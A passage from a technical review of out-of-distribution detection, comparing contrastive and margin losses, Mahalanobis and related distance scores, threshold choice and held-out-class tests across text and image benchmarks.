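| CIFAR-10 | Cross-entropy | 37.9% | 29.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | SupCon | 16.5% | 11.1% |
| ImageNet | Cross-entropy | 87.4% | 54.7% |
| ImageNet | SupCon | 63.2% | 38.5% |

The loss mattered more than the score on CIFAR-10 but less on ImageNet. The effect of the loss is hard to isolate, though, because the CIFAR-10 network with SupCon trained for 500 passes through the data and the cross-entropy network for only 100.

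### What training has to change

A contrastive loss improves the Mahalanobis score only if it shrinks the clusters by a larger factor than it shrinks their distance to unknown inputs. For example, an unknown input could lie halfway between the earlier one-dimensional classes at −3 and +3.

| Change | Class means | Spread | Unknown input | Squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −3 and +3 | 1 | 0 | 9 |
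| Halve only the spread | −3 and +3 | 0.5 | 0 | 36 |
| Halve the whole axis | −1.5 and +1.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 9 |
| Halve the spread, but the unknown input moves | −3 and +3 | 0.5 | 2 | 4 |

The scores of ID inputs stay the same in every row because the Mahalanobis distance measures them in units of their own spread. If each class follows a normal distribution, about 95% of ID inputs score below 3.84. The unknown input scores above 3.84 in all four rows, but only slightly above it in the last, even though the clusters there are twice as tight as in the first.

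Halving the whole axis corresponds to the shortcut described earlier, in which the network lowers the margin loss by shrinking all its embeddings. This does not change the Mahalanobis score, or the nearest-neighbor and cosine scores, which rescale every embedding to length 1. The last row is possible because training never includes unknown inputs.

A squared distance of 9 is large in one dimension, but a RoBERTa-large embedding has 1,024 dimensions, and each adds to the total. If the embeddings are Gaussian, the squared distances of ID inputs average 1,024 with a standard deviation of about 45, and the 95% threshold is near 1,100. An unknown input that differs from the reviews in only one direction would have to be almost nine standard deviations away in that direction to have an even chance of exceeding the threshold. Detection therefore requires either a very large deviation in a few directions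 or a moderate one in many.

### The main experiment of Zhou, Liu and Chen

Zhou and colleagues tested the margin loss on RoBERTa-large with four ID datasets. SST-2 and IMDB contain film reviews, TREC-10 contains questions sorted by answer type, and 20 Newsgroups contains posts sorted by topic. For each ID dataset, the OOD inputs came from the other ID datasets with different tasks, two machine translation datasets, and two datasets of sentence pairs for judging whether one sentence follows from the other. IMDB reviews did not count as OOD for SST-2, since both datasets concern the sentiment of film reviews.

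They trained each classifier with cross-entropy alone, with cross-entropy plus SupCon, and with cross-entropy plus the margin loss. Five random seeds for each combination make 60 training runs. They then scored the test inputs by maximum softmax probability, energy, Mahalanobis distance and cosine similarity. The energy score is

$$S_{energy}(x) = -\log \sum_k e^{z_k}$$

Unlike softmax probabilities, the energy score changes when the same amount is added to every logit. It is about 5.9 for logits of −6 and −8 and about −4.1 for logits of 4 and 2.

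With the Mahalanobis score, the averages over the four ID datasets were:

| Training loss | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 98.5% | 7.3% |
| Cross-entropy and SupCon | 98.3% | 10.5% |
| Cross-entropy and margin loss | 99.5% | 1.7% |

Switching from softmax to the Mahalanobis score had a much larger effect than adding either contrastive loss. The softmax baseline, trained without a contrastive loss, had an FPR95 of 35.0%, and the change of score accounts for about 28 of the 33 points between that baseline and the best result. The margin loss removed about three-quarters of the remaining errors at the 95% threshold, while SupCon made detection slightly worse. These OOD texts differ from the training data in task and usually in style, which makes them easier to detect than the held-out newsgroup topics that Zhou and colleagues tested separately.

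The margin loss barely helped the softmax score, whose FPR95 went from 35.0% to 33.7%. With two classes, the softmax probabilities depend on the embedding only through

$$z_1 - z_2 = (w_1 - w_2)\cdot h + b_1 - b_2$$

With two classes, the softmax probabilities depend on the position of $h$ along only one of its 1,024 directions. Suppose the negative and positive reviews are centered at (−3, 0) and (3, 0), with a standard deviation of 1 in each direction, and the train question is at (3, 6). The classifier separates the reviews by their horizontal position, so it gives the question the same probabilities as an average positive review. The question's squared Mahalanobis distance from the positive class is 36. If the margin loss halves the vertical standard deviation and the question stays where it is, the squared distance rises to 144, but the softmax probabilities don't change. With more classes,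 the probabilities can depend on more directions, up to one fewer than the number of classes.

Zhou and colleagues also tested the L1 distance (the sum of the absolute differences between coordinates), the L2 (Euclidean) distance and the cosine distance. In *MahaVar*, Kim and Yoon (2026) found only small differences between distances to the nearest class on ImageNet. The average AUROC was 86.7% for L1, 87.4% for L2 and 87.8% for the Mahalanobis distance, which they computed on embeddings of length 1.

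### A repeat with a smaller model

*Holistic Sentence Embeddings for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection* repeats the comparison using RoBERTa-base, which is about a third the size of RoBERTa-large. The figures are FPR95 with the Mahalanobis score, averaged over five seeds.

| ID dataset | Cross-entropy | With SupCon | With margin loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 48.8% | 49.0% | 29.4% |
| IMDB | 2.9% | 4.1% | 0.2% |
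| TREC-10 | 2.3% | 5.0% | 1.7% |
| 20 Newsgroups | 15.8% | 21.6% | 18.5% |
| Average | 17.4% | 19.9% | 12.5% |

The margin loss again improves detection on average, and SupCon again does not. But nearly all of the average improvement comes from SST-2, and the margin loss makes detection worse on 20 Newsgroups. The batch size of 16 may be one reason, because with 20 classes it leaves almost half the anchors without a positive.

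The result also depends on which vector represents the text. The usual embedding is the last layer's vector for a special token at the start of the text. Averaging the vectors of all tokens in all layers reduced the average FPR95 to 3.1% without a contrastive loss. Much of that gain may come from sensitivity to the source and style of the text, so averaging may not be a better method than the margin loss. For a classifier trained on SST-2, the averaged embedding raised the AUROC for flagging IMDB reviews from 69.9% to 97.6%, even though those reviews belong to known classes and a detector shouldn't reject them. In two tests where only the classes were new, the averaged embedding improved AUROC by 0.4 and 0.3 points.

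### Mahalanobis++ and MahaVar

The Mahalanobis score detects OOD inputs well on some image networks and poorly on others that classify just as accurately. In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) trace this to the lengths of the embeddings, which vary far more than they would if each class followed a Gaussian distribution with the shared covariance. In the affected networks, inputs with short embeddings got low OOD scores whether they were ID or not. For example, a plain black image often produces weak activations and therefore a short embedding, so the detector may accept it as ID.

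The proposed remedy is to rescale every embedding to length 1 before computing the class means, the covariance matrix and the score. This reduced FPR95 in 41 of 44 image networks trained or fine-tuned on ImageNet. The average fell from 42.5% to 34.9%, compared with 48.9% for nearest neighbors. The largest drop was in a ResNet-50 trained with SupCon, from 95.5% to 44.5%. SupCon compares only the directions of embeddings, so its training doesn't directly limit how much their lengths vary.

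In two of the three exceptions, both Vision Transformers, the lengths were already well behaved and rescaling raised FPR95 by almost three points. Rescaling also discards any class information in the lengths. For example, two classes centered at (1, 0) and (3, 0) would both end up with a mean of (1, 0). The benefit for Zhou and colleagues' text classifiers is uncertain, because the margin loss uses ordinary distances and could produce such an arrangement, and because Müller and Hein tested only image networks.

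Kim and Yoon start from Mahalanobis++ and add information about the other classes. They observed that an ID image tends to be close to one class mean and similarly far from all the rest, while the distances of an OOD image are more even. Writing $d_c$ for the squared Mahalanobis distance to class $c$, their score, MahaVar, is

$$S_{MahaVar}(x) = \min_c d_c - \alpha\,\mathrm{Var}_c(d_c)$$

Suppose there are ten classes and two inputs, each at a squared distance of 4 from its nearest class. The first input is at a squared distance of 10 from each of the other nine classes, so the variance of its ten squared distances is 3.24. The second is at a squared distance of 6 from each of the other nine, which gives a variance of 0.36. The second input gets the higher OOD score because its variance is lower.

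| Score | ImageNet AUROC | ImageNet FPR95 | CIFAR-100 AUROC | CIFAR-100 FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 80.8% | 66.4% | 78.7% | 79.9% |
| Nearest neighbors | 83.4% | 63.1% | 78.4% | 78.7% |
| Mahalanobis | 80.2% | 62.9% | 66.9% | 90.7% |
| Mahalanobis++ | 87.8% | 47.4% | 82.8% | 70.3% |
| MahaVar | 88.6% | 44.7% | 83.8% | 68.0% |

The table shows Kim and Yoon's averages over near-OOD and far-OOD images, with three networks for ImageNet. Rescaling the embeddings brought most of the improvement, and the variance term added about one point of AUROC. The variance alone is a poor score, with an AUROC of 59.9% on ImageNet. Kim and Yoon also used OOD validation images to help choose $\alpha$, which the stricter setting of Zhou and colleagues doesn't allow. Kim and Yoon report a ratio-based version without $\alpha$ that did about as well on one of the three networks.

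With only two classes, the variance term adds little new information. The variance of two distances is $(d_1 - d_2)^2/4$, which under the Gaussian model equals the squared difference between the two logits. For a sentiment classifier, MahaVar would therefore combine the Mahalanobis distance with the classifier's confidence. This could even make detection worse if the embeddings weren't normalized to length 1, because an input could then lie much farther from the rest. In the one-dimensional example, the input at 10 has a variance of 3,600 and the average positive review has 324, so with $\alpha = 0.1$ the input at 10 would be scored as *more* familiar than the review.

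No score is best in every setting. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) compared a wide range of scores on image classifiers and measured how close each network was to neural collapse, where each class forms a tight cluster and the class means are evenly spaced. Scores based on class prototypes or decision boundaries did better in the more collapsed networks. That fits the results of Zhou and colleagues, whose loss pushes networks toward collapse and whose best score measures distance to class means.

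They also trained a simple model to recommend a shortlist of scores from the collapse measurements alone, without OOD examples. On a type of network it had not trained on, the average gap between the best score on the shortlist and the best available score was 55% to 80% smaller than the gap for any single fixed score. Someone without OOD data would still have to choose from the shortlist.

### Setting the threshold

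ID data is enough to set the detector's threshold. For the nearest-neighbor score, *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) sorts the scores of $n$ reference examples from low to high and uses the one at position $n(1-\alpha)$ as the threshold, where $\alpha$ is now the share of ID inputs to reject. With 1,000 reviews and $\alpha = 5\%$, the threshold is the 950th score. The same procedure works for any of the scores above.

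It is better to set the threshold using reviews that the network has not trained on. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier note that neural collapse often occurs on training data but not on test data. When this happens, new reviews lie further from their class means than the training reviews do, so a threshold set to reject 5% of the training reviews would reject more than 5% of the new ones.

The threshold is also less reliable when it is set on fewer reviews. A threshold set on 1,000 held-out reviews to reject 5% will usually reject between 3.6% and 6.4% of future ones. For a target of 0.5%, only five of the 1,000 reviews lie above the threshold, so the estimate is very rough. FPR95 doesn't reflect this uncertainty because benchmarks normally set the threshold on the same ID test inputs they evaluate on.

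A single threshold can also treat the classes unequally. Suppose positive reviews have a spread of 0.5 and negative reviews 1.5. The shared covariance matrix averages the two variances, so negative reviews look unusually distant. A threshold that rejects 5% of all reviews would then reject about 10% of the negative ones and almost none of the positive ones. Müller and Hein found signs of this on ImageNet, where the images that one network wrongly rejected at the 95% threshold came from 634 of the 1,000 classes. Rescaling the embeddings raised this to 728 classes.

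### When OOD inputs are rare

A detector with an excellent FPR95 can still raise mostly false alarms. Suppose the sentiment classifier receives 10,000 messages, of which 100 are OOD, and the detector has the 1.7% FPR95 from Zhou and colleagues' main experiment. It flags about 98 of the OOD messages, but also 5% of the 9,900 in-distribution reviews, or 495. About one in six of the 593 flags is correct.

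In general, if a share $\pi$ of the inputs is OOD, and the detector flags a share $t$ of those and a share $r$ of the ID inputs, the probability that a flag is correct is

$$P(\text{OOD} \mid \text{flag}) = \frac{\pi t}{\pi t + (1-\pi) r}$$

With $t = 98.3\%$ and $r = 5\%$, this gives:

| Share of inputs that are OOD | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.9% |
| 1% | 16.6% |
| 10% | 68.6% |
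| 50% | 95.2% |

The margin loss hardly changes these figures. The detector trained with cross-entropy alone has an FPR95 of 7.3%. At 1% OOD inputs, 15.8% of its flags are correct, and an FPR95 of zero would raise that only to 16.8%, because the false alarms come from the decision to reject 5% of ID inputs. The margin loss does reduce the number of missed OOD messages, from about seven in 100 to about two.

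Reducing false alarms requires a stricter threshold. If the detector rejected only 0.5% of reviews and still caught 80 of the 100 OOD messages, about 62% of its flags would be correct. Neither FPR95 nor AUROC gives the detection rate at that threshold, so anyone who expects few OOD inputs should measure it directly. The right threshold also depends on what happens to flagged messages, which Zhou and colleagues suggest rejecting or passing to a model that can handle them. Five wrongly flagged reviews for every real OOD message may be acceptable if a second model takes over, but less so if the system refuses to answer.

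## Whether separating known classes exposes unknown ones

The hypothesis of Zhou and colleagues is about unknown inputs, but their loss compares only known ones. The argument connecting the two has four steps:

1. Clusters that are tight on the training data stay tight on new ID inputs.
2. The features that separate the known classes also register what is different about unknown inputs.
3. Unknown inputs therefore land outside the clusters, and farther out relative to the clusters' width than they would without the loss.
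4. A distance score then detects them.

### New inputs have to land in the clusters too

Tight training clusters help little if new reviews scatter widely around them, because the detector has to accept those reviews. Zhou and colleagues partly avoid this problem by computing the class means and covariance matrix from validation examples, which the network has not trained on. The matrix then describes the spread of new inputs.

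The drawback is that the covariance matrix is estimated from a small sample. SST-2 has 872 validation sentences, so once the two class means are estimated, the matrix can capture variation in at most 870 of RoBERTa-large's 1,024 directions. Zhou and colleagues use a pseudo-inverse, which gives the other directions a weight of zero, so their score ignores at least 154 directions for SST-2 and at least 485 for TREC-10, which has 545 validation questions in six classes. An input that differed from a class mean only in those directions would get a score of zero, the lowest possible.

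This did little harm on far-OOD text. With the margin loss on SST-2, a threshold that accepts 95% of the *test* reviews also accepted only 0.6% of the OOD texts (FPR95). New reviews must have stayed closer to the clusters than nearly all the OOD texts.

Li and colleagues object, however, that a distance score measures how far an input's features are from those seen in training, not whether the input comes from a different distribution. An unusual ID input, such as a film review written in verse, might land far from both clusters.

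### A network that confuses dogs with cats

Li and colleagues also give a simple counterexample to the idea that separating known classes reveals unknown ones. They trained a ResNet-18 on the airplanes, cats and trucks in CIFAR-10, then used the dogs as OOD images. The Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 53.7%, barely better than chance. Fur and legs are enough to tell a cat from an airplane or a truck, and dogs have both. The model didn't need to learn features that distinguish cats from dogs, and their embeddings overlapped heavily.

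They then looked for the same problem in four larger or more varied cases, all of them networks trained on ImageNet. For each network, they trained a linear classifier on the embeddings of both ID and OOD images and tested it on new images. A real detector has no OOD examples to learn from, so they treated this classifier as a stand-in for the best possible detector. It still made errors on the harder OOD sets, which they called irreducible errors.

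"Irreducible" is too strong for a linear classifier. If the OOD embeddings surrounded an ID cluster, no flat boundary could separate them, but a distance score could do so perfectly. The dog experiment doesn't depend on this assumption, because the distance score failed there.

### Does the problem carry over to contrastive losses?

The networks in these experiments were ordinary classifiers. A contrastive loss arranges the known classes differently but uses the same labels. In the example with airplanes, cats and trucks, the repulsion term of the margin loss is zero once the three classes are far enough apart, even if the embedding contains nothing that would distinguish a dog.

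The attraction term could even make matters worse, because it penalizes differences between cats. Suppose one coordinate of the embedding records snout length. Cats average 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and a typical dog is at 3. The coordinate also has some unrelated variation that the network can't remove, with a standard deviation of 0.2. If the network multiplies snout length by a weight $w$, the dog's squared Mahalanobis distance from the cats along this coordinate is

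$$\frac{(3w)^2}{w^2 + 0.2^2}$$

| Weight on snout length | Variance among cats | Squared distance of the dog |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.04 | 8.7 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 1.8 |
| 0 | 0.04 | 0 |

Reducing the weight from 1 to 0.1 removes about 95% of the variance among cats, so the attraction term falls. It also moves the dog from well above the 95% threshold (3.84 in one dimension) to well below it.

This applies only to details that vary within a class. If all the cats in the training set have pointed ears, the attraction term doesn't penalize a feature for pointed ears, and a dog with floppy ears would stand out. But the loss doesn't reward that feature either, unless it helps separate cats from airplanes and trucks.

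Ordinary cross-entropy training can also discard such details, because it too can lead to neural collapse. *Towards Understanding Neural Collapse* (2023) links the collapse to low training loss and strong weight decay, without a contrastive term. The margin loss therefore strengthens a tendency already present in the classifiers Li and colleagues tested.

*Supervised Momentum Contrastive Learning for Few-Shot Classification* (2021) gives some direct evidence of where networks place images from new classes. It calls the loss of detail "supervision collapse". In one example, a network placed a photograph from a new class near the training class "buckeye", apparently because the photograph contained a red circle. At least two of a new image's nearest neighbors came from the same training class in 55.3% of cases with ProtoNets, a method that classifies images by their distance to class averages,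 and in 39% with a supervised contrastive method.

### Keeping more detail is not enough

If discarded detail were the only problem, training with a loss that keeps more of it should improve detection of unknown classes. *Understanding the properties and limitations of contrastive learning for Out-of-Distribution detection* (Keshtmand, Santos-Rodriguez and Lawry, 2022) tested this with MoCo, which trains without class labels. MoCo pulls two altered copies of the same image together and pushes all other images away, including those of the same class, so the network has to represent what makes each image distinct.

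The table compares MoCo with cross-entropy and SupCon, each with a ResNet-50. It gives AUROC for a Mahalanobis score with a separate covariance matrix for each class.

| Training images | OOD images | Cross-entropy | SupCon | MoCo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 87.5% | 90.2% | 78.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 73.1% | 74.6% | 61.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 89.1% | 95.0% | 90.8% |
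| CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 85.8% | 81.8% | 82.8% |

MoCo was far behind in the first two rows, where the OOD images resemble the training images, but it was competitive on house numbers. Keshtmand and colleagues suggest that MoCo's features mostly describe what all the training images have in common, and that near-OOD images share those properties. MoCo also separated the classes much less than SupCon did.

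The first two rows also bear on whether Li and colleagues' objection carries over. SupCon improves AUROC by 2.7 and 1.5 points, so it helps only a little with similar images. The larger gain, on the first pair, disappeared when Keshtmand and colleagues used a density estimate that ignores class labels. With that score, cross-entropy had an AUROC of 88.3% and SupCon 88.2%.

In one of their measurements, embeddings varied substantially in more directions with SupCon than with cross-entropy on four of five training sets, which goes against the worry about discarded detail. But the measurement included variation between classes, so it doesn't show how much detail survived within them. SupCon also differs from the margin loss in that its attraction fades as classes separate.

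*A Theoretical Framework for Preventing Class Collapse in Supervised Contrastive Learning* analyzes mixtures of a supervised loss and a self-supervised one like MoCo's, and derives guidelines for balancing them so that examples of the same class stay distinct from each other. Such a mixture is harder to use on text because it needs altered copies of each example.

### A theoretical case for dispersion

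Zou and colleagues offer a theoretical reason to expect that separating the known classes helps. Let $r_n$ be the average distance between an example and its class prototype, and $r_o$ the average distance between two prototypes. Their theorem for DHE states that with a distance-based score, the share of OOD inputs accepted as ID satisfies

$$\text{FPR} \propto \frac{r_n}{r_o}$$

The proof compares two volumes. The detector accepts any input inside a ball around a prototype, and the radius of these balls grows with $r_n$. Unknown inputs are spread over a larger ball, whose radius is assumed to be proportional to $r_o$. Moving the prototypes apart therefore spreads the unknown inputs over more space, and fewer of them fall into the accepted balls.

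The theorem depends mostly on its assumption about the larger ball, which is essentially that unknown inputs spread out when the known classes do. That is close to what the theorem is supposed to establish. If unknown dogs have the same embeddings as cats, moving the cats away from the trucks moves the dogs with them, and the detector accepts as many dogs as before. DHE also places its embeddings on a sphere of radius 1, which doesn't get larger when the prototypes move apart.

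The proof's last step also doesn't establish literal proportionality. In $D$ dimensions, the ratio of the volumes depends on $(r_n/r_o)^D$, and that step drops the exponent. The expressions with and without it only rise and fall together. With DHE's 128 dimensions, keeping the exponent would imply that reducing $r_n/r_o$ by 1% cuts false acceptances by 72%.

The experiments support the direction of the theorem. Zou and colleagues trained on CIFAR-100 with prototypes at several fixed angles:

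| Angle between prototypes | Average FPR95 | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 30° | 55.2% | 84.9% |
| 60° | 48.7% | 87.5% |
| 90° | 45.3% | 87.6% |
| 90.6° (the maximum) | 43.5% | 87.8% |

Going from 30° to 60° produces most of the gain in AUROC. The last step, from 90° to the maximum, changes the angle by only 0.6° and FPR95 by 1.8 points. DHE's FPR95 on CIFAR-100 had a standard deviation of 3.7 points between runs, so the 1.8-point difference could easily be due to chance. The OOD images were the house numbers, textures and scenes used in the usual tests, so the experiment provides little evidence about unknown classes that resemble known ones.

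### When the difference is there but the distance misses it

A distance score can fail even when the embedding captures what distinguishes an unknown input. Li and colleagues show this with the Mahalanobis score. They used both ID and OOD embeddings to find the main directions of variation, then kept only the 32 to 256 directions that gave the best AUROC. This raised AUROC by more than ten points on average and, for their Vision Transformers, closed nearly all of the gap to the linear classifier trained on OOD examples.

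Which directions work best depends on the OOD data, so there is no way to know which to keep without OOD examples. The 32 directions that worked best for one OOD dataset worsened detection of textures and of plant and animal photographs.

A calculation shows how large the effect can be. Suppose ID embeddings follow a Gaussian distribution in $D$ dimensions, and unknown inputs differ from them by $\delta$ standard deviations in a single direction. If $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $x$, then

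$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{direction known}} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\delta}{\sqrt{2}}\right) \qquad \text{AUROC}_{\text{Maha}} \approx \Phi\!\left(\frac{\delta^2}{2\sqrt{D+\delta^2}}\right)$$

| Shift | Direction known | Mahalanobis, 32 dimensions | Mahalanobis, 1,024 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 standard deviations | 98% | 76% | 56% |
| 6 standard deviations | almost 100% | 99% | 71% |

Ordinary variation in the other directions makes a shift in the relevant direction hard to detect. If a contrastive loss halved the class's spread in that direction and the unknown inputs stayed where they were, the shift would double from 3 to 6 standard deviations. That is the most that halving the spread could achieve, and with 1,024 dimensions AUROC would still be only 71%.

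*Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) reports gaps of this kind in real networks. For one RoBERTa model trained on 20 Newsgroups without the Mac hardware group, a linear classifier trained on labeled embeddings of Mac posts and posts from the other groups could separate the two with an AUROC of 91%. The better of two distance scores, Mahalanobis and nearest neighbors, reached only 57%. For a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-100, with CIFAR-10 as the OOD data, the figures were 95% and 64%. These were among the hardest cases. In most of the paper's near-OOD tests, the gap was between two and ten points.

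### Holding out a class

The most direct test of the argument is to remove one class from training and see whether the detector flags examples from that class. Zhou and colleagues did this for TREC-10 and 20 Newsgroups, choosing the held-out class at random and averaging the results of five trials.

| Training loss and score | TREC-10 AUROC | TREC-10 FPR95 | 20 Newsgroups AUROC | 20 Newsgroups FPR95 |
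|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, softmax | 73.7% | 56.5% | 76.4% | 80.7% |
| Cross-entropy, Mahalanobis | 75.5% | 56.1% | 77.2% | 74.1% |
| Margin loss, softmax | 64.1% | 66.4% | 74.6% | 82.0% |
| Margin loss, Mahalanobis | 76.6% | 61.3% | 78.5% | 72.7% |

With the Mahalanobis score, the margin loss raised AUROC by 1.1 points on TREC-10 and 1.3 points on 20 Newsgroups, but it worsened FPR95 on TREC-10 from 56.1% to 61.3%. AUROC can rise while FPR95 gets worse if training moves some unknown questions farther from the clusters and others closer. No combination reached an AUROC of 80%.

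The softmax results suggest the same problem. On TREC-10, the margin loss lowered the AUROC of the softmax score by almost ten points, so the classifier's confidence became less useful for identifying unknown questions. This would happen if the loss pulled unknown questions into the clusters of known ones. For example, if questions about places are held out, "What is the capital of Peru?" still looks much like a question about a thing, such as "What is the fastest fish?"

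Differences of about one point may be noise. Zhou and colleagues give no measure of variation for this test, and five trials can cover at most five of the 20 newsgroups. Balachandran's result for Mac hardware suggests that some groups are much harder than the average in the table. Even so, a loss that had learned to expose unknown classes should have had a larger effect here. The same loss removed about three-quarters of the remaining errors in the far-OOD tests.

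### Unseen traffic signs

Masana and colleagues had more success with images. They divided the Tsinghua traffic sign dataset into known classes (50%), classes available as training outliers (20%) and classes kept for testing (30%). The OOD test images were unseen signs, background patches from the same street scenes, and random noise. Background patches matter in practice because a sign detector will sometimes select a piece of wall or sky.

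The baseline was ODIN, a refinement of the softmax score for networks trained with cross-entropy. Without outliers, the pairwise contrastive loss lowered FPR95 from ODIN's 8.7% to 5.2% for unseen signs, a reduction of about 40%, and from 22.4% to 0.25% for background patches, a reduction of about 99%.

The unseen signs were also easier to recognize because Masana and colleagues had grouped signs that look alike, such as speed limits or turning arrows, and kept each group in one part of the split. They also ran ten random splits, in which a left-turn arrow might be known and a right-turn arrow unknown. On these splits, FPR95 for unseen signs was 20.9% with ODIN and 21.1% with the contrastive loss, although AUROC was still slightly higher with the contrastive loss, at 94.2% compared with 93.5%. For background patches, the contrastive loss kept its advantage, with an FPR95 of 1.9% compared with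 8.4% for ODIN.

On handwritten digits, the contrastive loss helped detect unknown classes that resemble known ones. Masana and colleagues trained a small network on the digits 2, 6 and 7 and tested it on 1, 5 and 9. FPR95 was 33.8% with cross-entropy and 21.1% with the contrastive loss. The contrastive embedding had five dimensions and the cross-entropy output only three, which may account for some of the difference.

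Both experiments changed the loss and the score at the same time. A Mahalanobis score on the cross-entropy network might have produced part of the improvement, as it did for Zhou and colleagues.

### What training on outliers adds

If the loss doesn't reliably push unknown inputs away, training can include some of them. Masana and colleagues repeated the traffic-sign experiment with three kinds of outliers. The table gives FPR95 on their original split.

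| Training outliers | Traffic signs | Background patches | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.23% | 0.25% | 0.07% |
| Other traffic signs | 4.38% | 0.17% | 0.00% |
| Background patches | 8.65% | 0.01% | 0.00% |
| Noise | 5.72% | 1.51% | 0.00% |

Each kind of outlier helped with OOD images of its own kind. Training on other signs improved the results in all three columns. Training on background patches made unseen signs much harder to detect and canceled almost all of the advantage over ODIN, which had an FPR95 of 8.74%. Pushing away patches of wall and sky teaches the network the features that distinguish signs in general from everything else, and unseen signs share those features. On the random splits, however, background patches had almost no effect on unseen signs, so they don't always make detection worse.

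In the digit experiment, training with the digits 0, 3, 4 and 8 as outliers cut the share of unseen digits that the network accepted at the 95% threshold from 21.1% to 0.16%. Four varied outlier digits were apparently enough for the network to reject nearly all images of the three unseen digits.

When Masana and colleagues trained a detector on CIFAR-10 with house numbers as outliers, it detected house numbers far better than other kinds of outliers. At the 95% threshold, it caught 99.8% of house numbers, but only 17.1% of images from TinyImageNet, a collection of everyday objects and animals, and 3.0% of images of random noise.

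Li and colleagues found the same limitation in a classifier with an extra class for OOD images. They trained it to recognize keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. It correctly assigned bottles and cans to the extra class because they resemble cups, but it did poorly on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines than to cups or skyscrapers.

A different loss can make better use of the training outliers, but it can't supply the kinds of outliers that are missing. *OOD Aware Supervised Contrastive Learning*, for instance, compares each outlier with all class prototypes and minimizes the logarithm of the summed exponentials of its similarities. The largest similarity dominates this sum, so training mainly pushes each outlier away from the nearest class. This directly trains the behavior that, in the four-step argument, should follow from separating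 the known classes, but only for the outliers in the training set.

### Which classes attract unknown inputs

Unknown inputs don't spread evenly over the known classes. Keshtmand and colleagues suspected that they tend to end up in the least distinctive class. To test this, they fitted one Gaussian to the embeddings of each class and another to the embeddings of the whole training set, then measured how much each class differed from the whole. The more a class resembled the whole training set, the more probability classifiers tended to give it on OOD images. (One sentence in the paper states the opposite, but it contradicts both the hypothesis and the reported correlation.)

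20 Newsgroups has a group for items for sale, where people advertise computers, cars and sports equipment, so its posts share vocabulary with many other groups. By this reasoning, a post on an unknown topic would be more likely to land there than in the hockey group.

The study measured which class the classifier chose, not whether a distance score would have flagged the image. But it suggests measuring a detector's errors separately for each predicted class. Keshtmand and colleagues propose, as future work, adding a penalty to the contrastive loss for classes that resemble the whole training set too closely.

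### When the "unknown" class was in the training data

Near-OOD tests can also be set up incorrectly. Balachandran found that a detector for business documents had an AUROC of 32.6%, far below chance. The detector measured how a document's embedding changed when parts of the network were switched off. The test treated memos as OOD, but the network had trained on memos and the examples used to fit the detector also included them, so the detector could be expected to score them as familiar.

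After Balachandran deleted the memos from the training data and retrained the network, AUROC rose to 91.1%, and the ordinary Mahalanobis score's AUROC rose from 55.5% to 93.7%. A poor near-OOD result can therefore come from the test itself.

The proposed warning sign is a class that a classifier trained with labels can separate almost perfectly from the rest, but that distance scores separate badly. Only one of 24 common pairings of image datasets showed this pattern, CIFAR-100 with CIFAR-10, and the cause was that these two datasets are hard to tell apart. The error also can't explain the weak results of Zhou and colleagues' held-out test, because they removed the held-out class before training.

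### Deliberate changes to an input

None of these tests use inputs altered to deceive the detector. *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection* (Fort, 2022) showed that small, deliberate changes can make an OOD image look ID to a detector, or the reverse, even when the detector uses a large pretrained network and performs very well on unaltered images. Both softmax and Mahalanobis scores were vulnerable. Combining several detectors helped, as did a variant of the Mahalanobis score that subtracts the distance to the training data as a whole, but neither removed the weakness. Fort did not test the margin loss. Its attraction and repulsion terms apply only to the training examples and do not directly limit how far a small change to an image can move its embedding.

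## The effect on accuracy for in-distribution data

Adding a margin loss to a sentiment classifier may make it less accurate on ordinary film reviews, and adding a detector will leave some valid reviews unanswered. Accuracy tables omit these unanswered reviews, although they are usually a much larger problem than the drop in accuracy.

### Keeping or dropping cross-entropy

Zhou and colleagues kept cross-entropy and added the contrastive loss to it. The accuracy of their classifiers barely changed:

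| Training loss | SST-2 | IMDB | TREC-10 | 20 Newsgroups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 96.4% | 95.3% | 97.7% | 93.6% |
| Cross-entropy and SupCon | 96.3% | 95.3% | 97.4% | 93.4% |
| Cross-entropy and margin loss | 96.3% | 95.3% | 97.5% | 93.9% |

The four changes in accuracy from the margin loss add up to zero. Most of them come from only a few texts, since 0.2 points on TREC-10 is one question out of 500, and 0.1 points on SST-2 is about two reviews out of 1,821. IMDB's 25,000 test reviews would reveal a smaller effect, but accuracy there stayed the same. SupCon didn't raise accuracy either, which Zhou and colleagues contrast with the improvement Gunel and colleagues found earlier.

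Masana and colleagues dropped cross-entropy and trained with the pairwise loss alone. Their results vary much more:

| Training images | Cross-entropy | Pairwise loss |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 80.1% | 54.0% |
| House numbers | 93.8% | 68.7% |
| Traffic signs, main split | 98.3% | 98.9% |
| Traffic signs, random splits | 99.3% | 99.2% |
| Handwritten digits 2, 6 and 7 | 99.7% | 99.5% |

In the first two rows, the models trained with the pairwise loss also saw outliers during training, with house numbers as the outliers for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10 images as the outliers for house numbers. The outliers are probably not the main cause of the lower accuracy, since a rival method that also trained on OOD images but kept cross-entropy reached 80.6% and 94.2% on the same two datasets. On the main traffic-sign split, accuracy stayed between 98.6% and 99.0% when outliers were added to the pairwise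 loss.

Task difficulty may explain part of the pattern, because CIFAR-10 is harder to classify than traffic signs. But cross-entropy got almost 94% of the house numbers right, and the pairwise loss still did 25 percentage points worse. The experiments also used different networks, so the cause remains unclear.

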